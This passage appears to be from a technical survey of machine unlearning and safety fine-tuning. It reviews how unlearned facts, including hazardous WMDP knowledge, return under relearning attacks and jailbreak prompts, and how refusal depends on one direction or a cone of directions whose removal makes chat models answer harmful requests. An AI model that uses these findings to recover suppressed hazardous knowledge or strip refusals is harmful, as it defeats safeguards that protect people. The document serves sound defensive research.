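Nobody can read a large language model's weights this completely, so researchers train the model further to test what its weights retain. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a test similar to Kaleem's relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so if the model recovers an answer that was not in the fine-tuning data, that answer must still have been in the weights.

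In one study, researchers used gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to make a model unlearn facts written as plain sentences. They then used multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it. The model had learned the facts in its original training, and they covered historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

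Practice with the format and the subject could account for some of this recovery. Deeb and Roger ran a control for this on one other dataset, a set of invented birthdays that they had to teach Llama 3 before unlearning. When the model had never been taught the birthdays, retraining it on some of them brought accuracy on the others to at most 31.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. Practice therefore explains little of any large recovery on this dataset.

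But two of the three methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, showed little recovery on the birthdays. The models reached less than 35 per cent of the original's accuracy, and guessing would reach about 25 per cent if the original answered nearly every question correctly. All three methods failed on the facts from the original training, but there was no Llama 3 that had never been taught those facts to serve as a control. Only the RMU result on the birthdays has both a high recovery and a proper control.

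An earlier version of the study also reported recovery on the birthdays for the other two methods. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the recovery mostly disappeared once they removed the duplicates. They suspect that facts taught by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove than facts from the original training.

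To check that the test can expose hidden facts, the researchers taught birthdays to the first half of the layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. The test might still miss facts if an unlearning method left each one in a different part of the model, because restoring some would not restore the rest.

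*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers that had unlearned individual training images with a control, a network retrained without those images. In the main example, the forget set was a tenth of CIFAR-10's airplane pictures, chosen because they were unusual. The retrained network still labelled about half of them correctly, since it had learned from the other airplanes. The unlearned networks also labelled about half correctly at first. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, several of them labelled nearly all the forgotten images correctly, while the retrained network stayed at about half.

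The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten images, and the control received the same fine-tuning, so neither new training on those images nor a general readiness to learn explains the difference. However, the finding concerns memorised exceptions. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that unlearned and retrained networks behave alike on typical airplanes, because a network can learn to classify these from the remaining airplanes.

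### Why relearning can be fast when a probe finds nothing

A fact can be absent from every activation and still return at once, as an example with a few weights shows. Suppose a network recognises each person's name and sends a signal through a shared gate with weight $c$. Another weight, $v_i$, connects person $i$ to the right city, so the city's score is $s_i=c\,v_i$. In the trained network, all these weights are 1.

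Unlearning sets $c$ to 0 but leaves each $v_i$ at 1. The network still identifies the person before the gate, but nothing passes through the gate, so no activation encodes a city and a probe tested on new people can't detect one at any layer.

Suppose we now fine-tune the network on one forgotten person, T, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-s_T)^2$ and a learning rate of 1. The first step adds $(1-s_T)\,v_T=1$ to the gate weight and $(1-s_T)\,c=0$ to $v_T$. This reopens the gate, so the score for every other forgotten person also rises from 0 to 1, although none of them was in the fine-tuning data. In a network that never learned these people, the gate is open but every $v_i$, including $v_T$, is 0. The same step sets $v_T$ to 1 and changes nothing else, so the network learns only T's city.

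More generally, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on fact T changes the score of another fact V by about

$$\Delta s_V\approx\eta\,(1-s_T)\;\nabla s_V\cdot\nabla s_T,$$

where $\nabla s$ lists how strongly a score responds to each weight. In the order $c$, $v_T$, $v_V$, both lists are (1, 0, 0) in the unlearned network, so their product is 1. In the never-taught network they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the product is 0. Facts return together when changing the same weights would restore them all.

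*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) examines this in knowledge-graph embeddings. These models store a list of numbers for each entity, such as a person or a city, and use the lists to score facts that connect two entities. An unlearning method makes the model forget a fact by shifting the numbers for its entities, which also worsens the scores of other true facts about them. Further training on those other facts moves the numbers back, which also restores the forgotten fact.

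In one test by Fazel and colleagues, a model unlearned with the GraphDPO method at first ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as a retrained model did. Ordinary further training on other facts then undid about as much forgetting as the method had achieved. The researchers count only recovery beyond what the retrained model shows after the same training, because facts in a graph help predict one another, so even a retrained model recovers some of them.

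A similar calculation explains how training on the retain set alone can undo an edit. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the unlearned and original weights. The original training ended where the retain loss was nearly flat, so after a small edit the slope of that loss is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is a table describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Each training step then changes the edit to

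$$\Delta\leftarrow(I-\eta H)\,\Delta.$$

After $n$ steps of gradient descent on retain data with learning rate $\eta$, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$ of the edit remains along a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$. After 50 steps, half a per cent remains if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, and 95 per cent remains if it is 0.001. Training on retain data therefore undoes the parts of an edit that harm performance on that data and leaves most of the rest. If those harmful parts also hid the concept, the concept returns.

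### Distance and barriers

This account assumes a small edit, so a network that has moved further from its original weights might be harder to restore. That is what Siddiqui and colleagues report for image classifiers. Across unlearning methods, resistance to relearning went with a greater straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. It also depended on linear mode connectivity, which describes whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks:

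$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the original and unlearned weights. If the loss rises sharply somewhere between them, a barrier separates the two networks, and gradient descent is less likely to return from $\theta_u$ to $\theta_0$.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed this line in language models. In unlearning, a barrier can be either a rise in the loss on the retain set or a fall in the loss on the forget set. On MUSE, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles or books, the models behaved much like the original for much of the way and then changed quickly. They stopped reproducing the text word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about it, a pattern Cheng and Amiri call "suppress first, unlearn later".

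The order may partly reflect how the two abilities are measured. A model has to get every token right to recite a 50-token passage, so if its accuracy on each token falls from 99 to 95 per cent, its chance of reciting the whole passage falls from about 60 to 8 per cent. The same drop hardly affects its accuracy on a question with a short answer. Also, "first" and "later" describe positions along the line, not stages of unlearning, because training didn't follow that line.

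On TOFU, Cheng and Amiri found a barrier between the retrained model and the model produced by each unlearning method except NPO. They infer that most methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. A smooth path is harder to interpret, because it can also connect two badly damaged models, as happened with gradient ascent. Even models along a single smooth curve can differ in what they reveal about their training data. With RMU on news articles, memorisation scores stayed much the same along the curve, but a measure of how easily an attacker can tell which texts were in the training data swung between its extremes of −100 and 100.

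### Where the change falls

Distance is a flawed predictor because adding enough random noise to the weights can move a model any distance, but it also ruins the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that which weights an edit changes matters more than how far it moves the model. In a layer where $W_{ij}$ connects incoming activation $x_j$ to unit $i$, the gradient for that weight is $x_j$ times a term that depends on the unit. If $x_j$ is zero on all the fine-tuning data, the weight can't change. An edit to weights whose inputs are active on forget data but inactive on retain data should therefore survive training on the retain set.

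Their forget-retain alignment gap measures how well an edit fits this pattern. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical sizes of the incoming activation on forget and retain data, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Each weight gets two importance scores:

$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}.$$

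If $D$ contains the squared change in each weight, the gap is $\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$. It is high when the edit mainly changes weights that matter more for the forget set. This formula can't give a value above 1, but Chen and colleagues report values up to 9.2, so they presumably rescale it.

The table gives their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B. Extraction strength measures how much of a forgotten answer the model can complete when given the beginning. Selective pruning deletes units that are more active on the forget set, while forget-retain pruning, which Chen and colleagues propose, deletes individual weights.

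| Method | Weight distance | Alignment gap | Extraction strength, unlearned | After training on retain set | After training on forget and retain sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | | | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
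| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far from the original, but the RMU model recovered far more. Selective pruning moved the weights furthest but resisted relearning less than forget-retain pruning did. Across 30 models of two sizes, excluding those that had collapsed, the amount of recovery had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the alignment gap and −0.36 with distance from the original weights. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger gap or distance always went with less recovery.) Without the models from the paper's own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

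The gap mainly distinguishes pruning from methods that spread small changes over the whole network. A higher gap should mean less recovery, but among the four such methods in the table, RMU has the highest gap and recovers the most, while NPO has the lowest and recovers the least. RMU also has the highest average gap and recovery on the 3B model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap ranks these methods only coarsely.

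A network can also resist relearning while still storing the information. In the gate example, suppose that only the forgotten people's signals pass through the gate. Training on anyone else then leaves the gate closed, because its incoming activation is zero. The edit survives such training indefinitely, but the weights behind the gate still store every city, and fine-tuning on a single forgotten person brings them all back.

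### Different weights for the same function

Weights can change without the network losing a concept. For example, reordering the units in a feed-forward layer does not change what the layer computes, but it moves the Harry Potter vector to another position. Comparing only the old position before and after would make the vector seem to have vanished. Searching every position would find it, but this fails when a concept is spread over many vectors that also contribute to other concepts, because possibly none of them has a recognisable list of top tokens.

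Rescaling can also make the measures of distance and location misleading. In the small three-class network, multiplying the A detector's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 changes no output. But it moves the weights by about 99, and the alignment gap, calculated without the head, is about 0.45 out of a possible 1 because the changed weights carry signals only on A inputs. A developer could score well on both measures without making the network forget anything.

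Deeb and Roger's definition of removal doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged. Suppose that a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would have been just as likely had the other year been correct. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the mutual information has to be zero:

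$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Reordering or rescaling the units in the same way for both answers leaves this quantity unchanged. But it is defined by comparing models trained on different answers, so nobody can calculate it from one finished model. If an attacker recovers the year more often than chance, the information must still be there. A failed attack doesn't show that the information is gone, because a better one might succeed. With invented facts, researchers could train many models on each answer, apply the same unlearning procedure to all of them, and test whether a classifier can tell from the weights which answer a model had learned.

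## Which methods change both the activations and the weights?

Random-label training can leave a class readable in the activations, and RMU can leave a fact in the weights after probes can no longer detect it. Researchers have designed several newer methods to avoid one failure or the other. Some force the features to change, some make changes that further training is slow to undo, and some start again from new weights. None of the main experiments on these methods combine a probe with a relearning test, so it isn't known whether any one method passes both tests.

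### Tying the head to the features

Gradient difference can hide a class by turning its row in the head away from its cluster. Gao and colleagues block this shortcut by tying the head to the features. Before each pass through the data, they compute the centre $\mu_k$ of every class and set that class's row to

$$w_k=\frac{\mu_k-\bar\mu}{\lVert\mu_k-\bar\mu\rVert},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the centres. The head then stays fixed while the unlearning loss changes the layers below it. Edit 1 in the small three-class network would no longer be possible, because A's row has to point towards A's centre.

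However, a tied head doesn't force the cluster to break up. If the whole class moves together, its row follows at the next update and the network recognises the class again. The class is hard to recognise only if its images spread out or mix with other classes. This probably explains why output accuracy on the forgotten class is much higher with a tied head than with an ordinary one, where it was zero or close to it. The table gives percentages for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

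| Method | Output, ordinary head | Output, tied head | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, tied head | Retained classes, tied head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | 0.00 | 80.70 | 92.49 | 85.71 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 78.07 | 92.57 | 84.68 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 54.50 | 67.09 | 68.02 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.78 | 74.79 | 60.68 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 12.91 | 85.29 | 31.16 | 91.79 |

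Probe accuracy fell by far the most with UNSIR. Gao and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both versions of UNSIR, so the tied head probably caused the fall. They also kept these settings the same for NegGrad+, whose probe accuracy didn't fall. For the other three methods, the learning rate was 20 to 50 times higher with the tied head, which could account for some of the change.

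Gao and colleagues write that tied heads consistently bring probe accuracy below the retrained network's, but only UNSIR does so in all six combinations of dataset and number of forgotten classes. UNSIR's probe accuracy of 31 per cent is far below the retrained network's 77 per cent, so the edit probably destroyed features that retraining would have kept. The extra computation is small, at one run of the data through the network per pass. Gao and colleagues didn't test how quickly the lower layers relearn the class.

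### Deleting a class's direction

Le and colleagues use the geometry of neural collapse to delete a class's direction from the features. In a fully collapsed network with $C$ classes, each class lies along a unit vector $v_i$. The tips of these vectors form a regular shape, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. The vectors add up to zero, and the dot product of any two is $-1/(C-1)$. To forget class $u$, their method, POUR, removes the component of every activation along $v_u$:

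$$P=I-v_uv_u^\top.$$

This sends the forgotten class to the origin, since $Pv_u=0$. For two retained classes $i$ and $j$,

$$Pv_i\cdot Pv_j=-\frac{1}{C-1}-\frac{1}{(C-1)^2}=-\frac{C}{(C-1)^2},\qquad \lVert Pv_i\rVert^2=1-\frac{1}{(C-1)^2}=\frac{C(C-2)}{(C-1)^2}.$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives a cosine of $-1/(C-2)$, the value for a regular simplex with $C-1$ corners. For example, projecting a tetrahedron along one of its corners leaves an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the projection hardly affects the retained vectors, which keep 99.4 per cent of their length.

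The simpler version, POUR-P, applies this projection just before the head. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero without lowering accuracy on the others. But $w\cdot(Pz)=(Pw)\cdot z$ for any row $w$ and activation $z$, so POUR-P is equivalent to editing the head, and every layer below it stays the same. In a collapsed network, even the projected features would still reveal the forgotten class, because its images would lie at the origin and those of the other classes about one unit away. A nearest-centre test would therefore identify it every time. Le and colleagues prove what they call "complete forgetting", which means that the head's output doesn't indicate which class these images belong to.

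POUR-D fine-tunes the layers below the head so that their features on forget images match the projected ones, using the loss $\lVert h_{\mathrm{new}}(x)-P\,h_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\rVert^2$. It needs only the forget set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent on the forgotten class and from 94.5 to 92.9 per cent on the others.

The features moved only slightly closer to those of a retrained network, though. On forget images, CKA with the retrained network was 0.31 after POUR-D, up from 0.26 for the original network, while fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 0.63. On CIFAR-100, but not in the first comparison, POUR-D lowered it, from 0.60 to 0.57. Le and colleagues also tested whether the activations revealed that an image had been in the training data. They guessed correctly 51.8 per cent of the time after POUR-D, compared with 56.7 per cent before. That test measures memory of individual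 images, and they ran neither a class probe nor a relearning test.

POUR works best when training has given each class its own direction. A developer who expects to delete a concept could try to arrange this by adding a training term that pulls the concept's examples towards one reserved direction and keeps other examples at right angles to it. In the small three-class network, the second feature is already used only for class A, so after Edit 2 a developer could set the A detector's incoming weights to zero. An A input would then produce the same activations as a blank input at every layer after the input. In a large model, the developer would have to choose the concept before training and make sure the network didn't also encode it elsewhere.

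### Making a known name look unknown

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's activations on names it has never seen as the target for unlearning. If the model is to forget Stephen King, its activations on his name should resemble those on an invented name. This target is a substitute, because language models have no class centres to delete and retraining one to see what forgetting should look like is usually too expensive.

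They run known and unknown names through the model and use sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. For each feature, they subtract how often it is active on unknown names from how often it is active on known ones. Features that score above 0.4 form the set $K$ of "known" features, and those below −0.4 form the set $U$ of "unknown" ones. At one layer, the loss for the name to be forgotten is

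$$L=\sum_{j\in K}\max(z_j+1,\,0)+\sum_{j\in U}\max(1-z_j,\,0),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ before the autoencoder's activation function. A "known" feature with a value of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and it adds nothing once it has fallen to −1. The loss therefore can't fall without limit, unlike that of gradient ascent. Yamashita and colleagues apply it to the last token of the name and pick a layer at random for each update, because training all layers at once was unstable.

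They tested the method on 100 real people and stopped training before accuracy on other people fell by more than 10 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on questions about the forgotten person fell from 81.1 to 46.8 per cent. The best competing method, RMU applied to the last token of the name, lowered it to 56.9 per cent. Accuracy on other people barely changed, from 83.9 to 83.5 per cent, while general factual knowledge fell from 68.9 to 65.8. In Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy on the forgotten person fell less, from 80.1 to 57.1 per cent.

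Unlearning left much of the knowledge accessible. The original Llama correctly answered 80.3 per cent of direct questions and 82.4 per cent of jailbreak prompts. After unlearning, those figures fell to 37.9 and 56.3 per cent. A jailbreak can't supply facts that it doesn't contain, so the model probably still held many of the answers it no longer gave to direct questions.

Yamashita and colleagues took the activation at the end of the name, found the 50 tokens it matched best in the model's embedding matrix, and counted how many related to the person. Gradient ascent hardly changed this number, while their method reduced it considerably in the middle and later layers. But they measured this at later checkpoints, trained where possible until the models answered none of the questions, and not on the less damaged models that produced the accuracy scores. The measure also has the same limitations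 as the logit lens. They also found that their method switched the "known" features off and the "unknown" ones on, which is what the loss trains the model to do.

The loss doesn't directly target the stored facts. If the "known" features work like the gate in the earlier example, closing the gate hides all the facts about a person, and fine-tuning on one of them might restore the others. The main experiments don't test this. The method also needs sparse autoencoders for the model's layers, which were already available for both models.

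### Changing what relearning restores slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined which changes in the activations relearning undoes. They split the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward layers on forget texts into principal components. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the few components with the largest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes. Relearning reversed much less of the change along minor components.

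Their explanation is that the leading components carry patterns shared by many texts, so fine-tuning on almost any similar text restores them. In a simplified, linear model of training, the share of the change along component $k$ that relearning reverses is about

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 4.5 per cent. The formula describes how the activations return to their old values, and the model may not need all of them back to answer correctly.

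The resulting method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the activations' components along the average activation and the first few principal components before comparing activations in the loss. Xiao and colleagues combine MCU with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes a layer's new outputs to be at right angles to its old ones. They also use CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an existing technique that removes leading components from the gradient before each update.

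They used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which scores only facts left out of the fine-tuning. The table gives percentages for two sets of hazardous questions and one set about historical dates.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Dates, unlearned | Dates, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | | 64.0 | | 68.4 | |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
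| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Most of the reduction in relearned accuracy comes from CIR. MCU alone lowers it by only 1 to 4 points, but adding MCU to CIR lowers it by a further 3 to 9 points, leaving it not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Using both lowers accuracy on MMLU by at most 1.3 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between unlearned and relearned accuracy, which shrinks from 17.0 to 5.7 points on the cyber questions when they add MCU to CIR. About half of that reduction occurs because accuracy before relearning rises from 20.2 to 25.9 per cent.

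A further experiment supports the idea that the leading components matter. When the researchers removed the same number of middle or random components instead, relearned accuracy was about the same as with CIR alone. But small changes in the method could have large effects. On the biology questions, relearned accuracy was 36.7 per cent with two directions removed and 24.3 per cent with four removed.

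The method takes little more compute than ordinary unlearning. However, the experiments don't include a model that never learned the facts, and according to the formula, an attacker who kept trying for longer would recover more of them.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Lee and colleagues replace all the weights. They make a model unlearn a skill, then train a new model from random weights to imitate the first model's token probabilities. For the unlearning step, they tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the model to give every token the same probability on forget data. They trained one set of models to forget Korean but keep English, and another to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

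They tested the results by fine-tuning each model on the forget data for 500 steps at several learning rates and taking the attacker's best result at each point. The models that had only been through unlearning recovered the skill quickly. The distilled models learned it much more slowly, and some of their curves almost matched that of a model trained on filtered data. RMU had the weakest result, on arithmetic, where the teacher also did poorly. It solved 62 per cent of the retained problems and 6.8 per cent of the forgotten ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for MaxEnt.

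Training a new model costs far more than editing an old one, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is a fresh set of random starting weights. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, this is a completely new start. In the main experiments, $\beta$ was 0.1 and $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. Repair continued until the model regained 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the retained skill, or had gone through the training data once.

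More damage made relearning slower and repair longer. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computation used, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The real saving is smaller, because that figure counts training steps and each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds roughly a third to the work.

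The evidence is weaker for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to it and tested it on hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers suspect they didn't repair the model enough, since they used an amount of text equal to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

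### Never teaching the concept

Filtering the data before training avoids the need to remove anything later. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models trained without Korean, or without multiplication and division, served as the benchmark for slow relearning. Fine-tuning can still teach them the missing skill.

A filter has to judge every document, which is easy when separating Korean from English but harder when hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering at this scale impractical, whereas their unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the training data. A filtered model may also piece a concept together from what remains, as with Spiderman and the photographs of people in costume. If the developer discovers the problem after training, filtering requires repeating the whole training run.

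The table compares the methods. The scores come from different tests and models, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Method | What it changes | Evidence on the forgotten concept | Effect on retained abilities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied head with UNSIR (Gao and colleagues) | Layers below the head, with the head following | Probe: 31%, against 77% after retraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.0 to 91.8% | One extra run of the data per pass |
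| POUR-D (Le and colleagues) | Layers below the head | CKA with retrained network: 0.31, against 0.26 before | CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.5 to 92.9% | Fine-tuning on the forget set |
| Autoencoder-guided (Yamashita and colleagues) | Activations on a name | Answers: from 81 to 47%; fewer related tokens in the activations at later checkpoints | Accuracy on other people from 83.9 to 83.5% | Autoencoders, then fine-tuning |
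| MCU with CIR (Xiao and colleagues) | Minor components of feed-forward outputs | Relearning: 26 to 32% | MMLU down by at most 1.3 points | PCA, then fine-tuning |
| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | All weights, from a random start | Relearning: sometimes close to filtering | Depends on the teacher | Training a new model |
| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | All weights, partly damaged | Relearning: matches filtering in small models | MMLU 4.88% lower in Gemma-2-2B | 60 to 80% of retraining steps in small models |
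| Filtering (Lee and colleagues) | The training data | Relearning: serves as the standard | Loses whatever else the filter removes | Labels for all data and full training |

### What fresh weights rule out

An edited model starts with the concept in its weights, so there is always the objection that some of it survived in a form nobody has tested for. A model with random starting weights contains nothing about the concept, so it can only have what enters during training. Let $Y$ be the forgotten answer, $O$ the teacher's outputs on the distillation texts and $\theta_s$ the new model's weights. If the texts and the random start are independent of $Y$, then

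$$I(\theta_s;Y)\le I(O;Y),$$

because no amount of training on the outputs can add information about $Y$ that they lack. If the teacher would give the same outputs whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the new model can't contain the year, and no attack can extract it. This holds even if the year is still in the teacher's weights. In the gate example, a new network that copies the unlearned one's outputs has no reason to form the links behind the closed gate.

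The argument depends on the teacher's outputs, which can still reveal what was unlearned. If NPO makes the right city reliably the least likely of the twelve, a new model can learn that pattern from the teacher's probabilities. MaxEnt is safer here because it aims to make every token equally likely. The texts used for distillation can also reveal what was unlearned. Lee and colleagues distilled on Korean as well as English, so the new model read Korean even though its teacher no longer predicted it well. The inequality doesn't cover that case, and only the relearning test shows that the new model learned little Korean.

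The argument also doesn't cover UNDO as Lee and colleagues used it. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, a fifth of every old weight remains. In the Gemma experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.25 and $\beta$ was 0, so the damage step only multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no random weights. Shrinking weights preserves their pattern, as Edit 3 did with the A detector, so any resistance to relearning has to come from the distillation that follows.

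## Does safety fine-tuning change what a model represents?

Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so they usually leave its knowledge in place and train it to refuse harmful requests. This safety fine-tuning may use example refusals, pairs of better and worse replies, or an unlearning loss. Afterwards, a model that once explained how to make a poison replies that it can't help.

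Different changes inside the model could produce the same refusal. The model may have lost the knowledge needed to explain the poison. It may have learned to represent the request as dangerous. Or it may already have had that knowledge and represented the request as dangerous, and learned only to refuse in response. In that last case, breaking the link between the representation and the refusal would bring the answer back.

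### Directions the earlier model left unused

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, gave an early account of how safety fine-tuning works. They trained small language models on an artificial language, which let them decide exactly what counted as unsafe. Each instruction named operations and the symbols to apply them to. Only the combination could be unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with a bicycle but not with a bomb. Safety fine-tuning taught the models to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a fixed "null" symbol.

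They compared supervised training on these answers, DPO, and an unlearning loss that also makes the harmful answer less likely. At each layer, they averaged the activations of safe inputs and of unsafe inputs to get two centres, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$, and computed for every input

$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_U\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert,$$

where $a(x)$ is the input's activation. The result is positive if the input lies nearer the safe centre. After fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning drove the clusters further apart than supervised training did.

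The weights changed little, and Jain and colleagues explain the clusters by where that small change points. Their explanation uses the idea of a null space, the set of inputs that a table of weights turns into zero. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to illustrate it. Suppose a harmless request arrives as (1, 0) and a harmful one as (0, 1), and let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

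The original weights $W$ add the two inputs and put the sum in the first output. Both requests therefore give (1, 0), and the later layers carry out both. The input (1, −1) is in the null space of $W$ because its two numbers cancel. The second output is always zero, so the direction (0, 1) is in the null space of the transpose $W^\top$.

Safety fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$. The harmless request still gives (1, 0), but the harmful one now gives (1, 1). The later layers can treat the second number as a signal to refuse. The first number, which is the signal to carry out the request, is still 1.

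In the artificial-language models, the output of $\Delta W$ lay mostly in directions that the earlier weights hardly used. This was much less true when a model was trained further on ordinary instructions. $\Delta W$ also acted strongly on unsafe inputs and barely on safe ones. The directions are only approximately unused, because Jain and colleagues ignored the weakest directions in the earlier weights, which together account for 1 per cent of the weights' squared size.

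They also tested whether the change causes refusal. Adding more than the full $\Delta W$ to the weights made the supervised fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ hardly affected them. In the two-number layer, a harmful request worded so that the layer's input is (0.9, 0.1) produces (1, 0.1), almost the same output as a harmless request.

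Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3. But they compared pretrained models with chat versions, which had also been trained to follow instructions, so safety training isn't the only possible cause. The artificial task also simplifies refusal, because every unsafe input had the same correct answer. This probably encouraged the model to treat unsafe inputs alike. After fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for about 62 per cent of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12 per cent among safe ones.

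### One direction, several or a cone

Models trained on ordinary language also seem to depend on very few directions when they refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that in each chat model tested, removing one direction from the activations made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, while adding more of that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

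A direction can control refusal without being the only one that does. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of such directions,

$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_kb_k,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. With two vectors, the cone contains every direction between them, and all of these strengthen refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Someone who searched such a model for a single direction could find one inside the cone and mistake it for the whole mechanism.

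*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off: the model refused harmful requests more often, but also refused harmless ones more often. A possible reason is that all the categories share a core of features, which were found using sparse autoencoders, along with other features that shaped the style of each refusal.

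These results are compatible. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part that drives refusal and a part specific to that category, and that all these parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The directions for any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the same shared part drives refusal in both.

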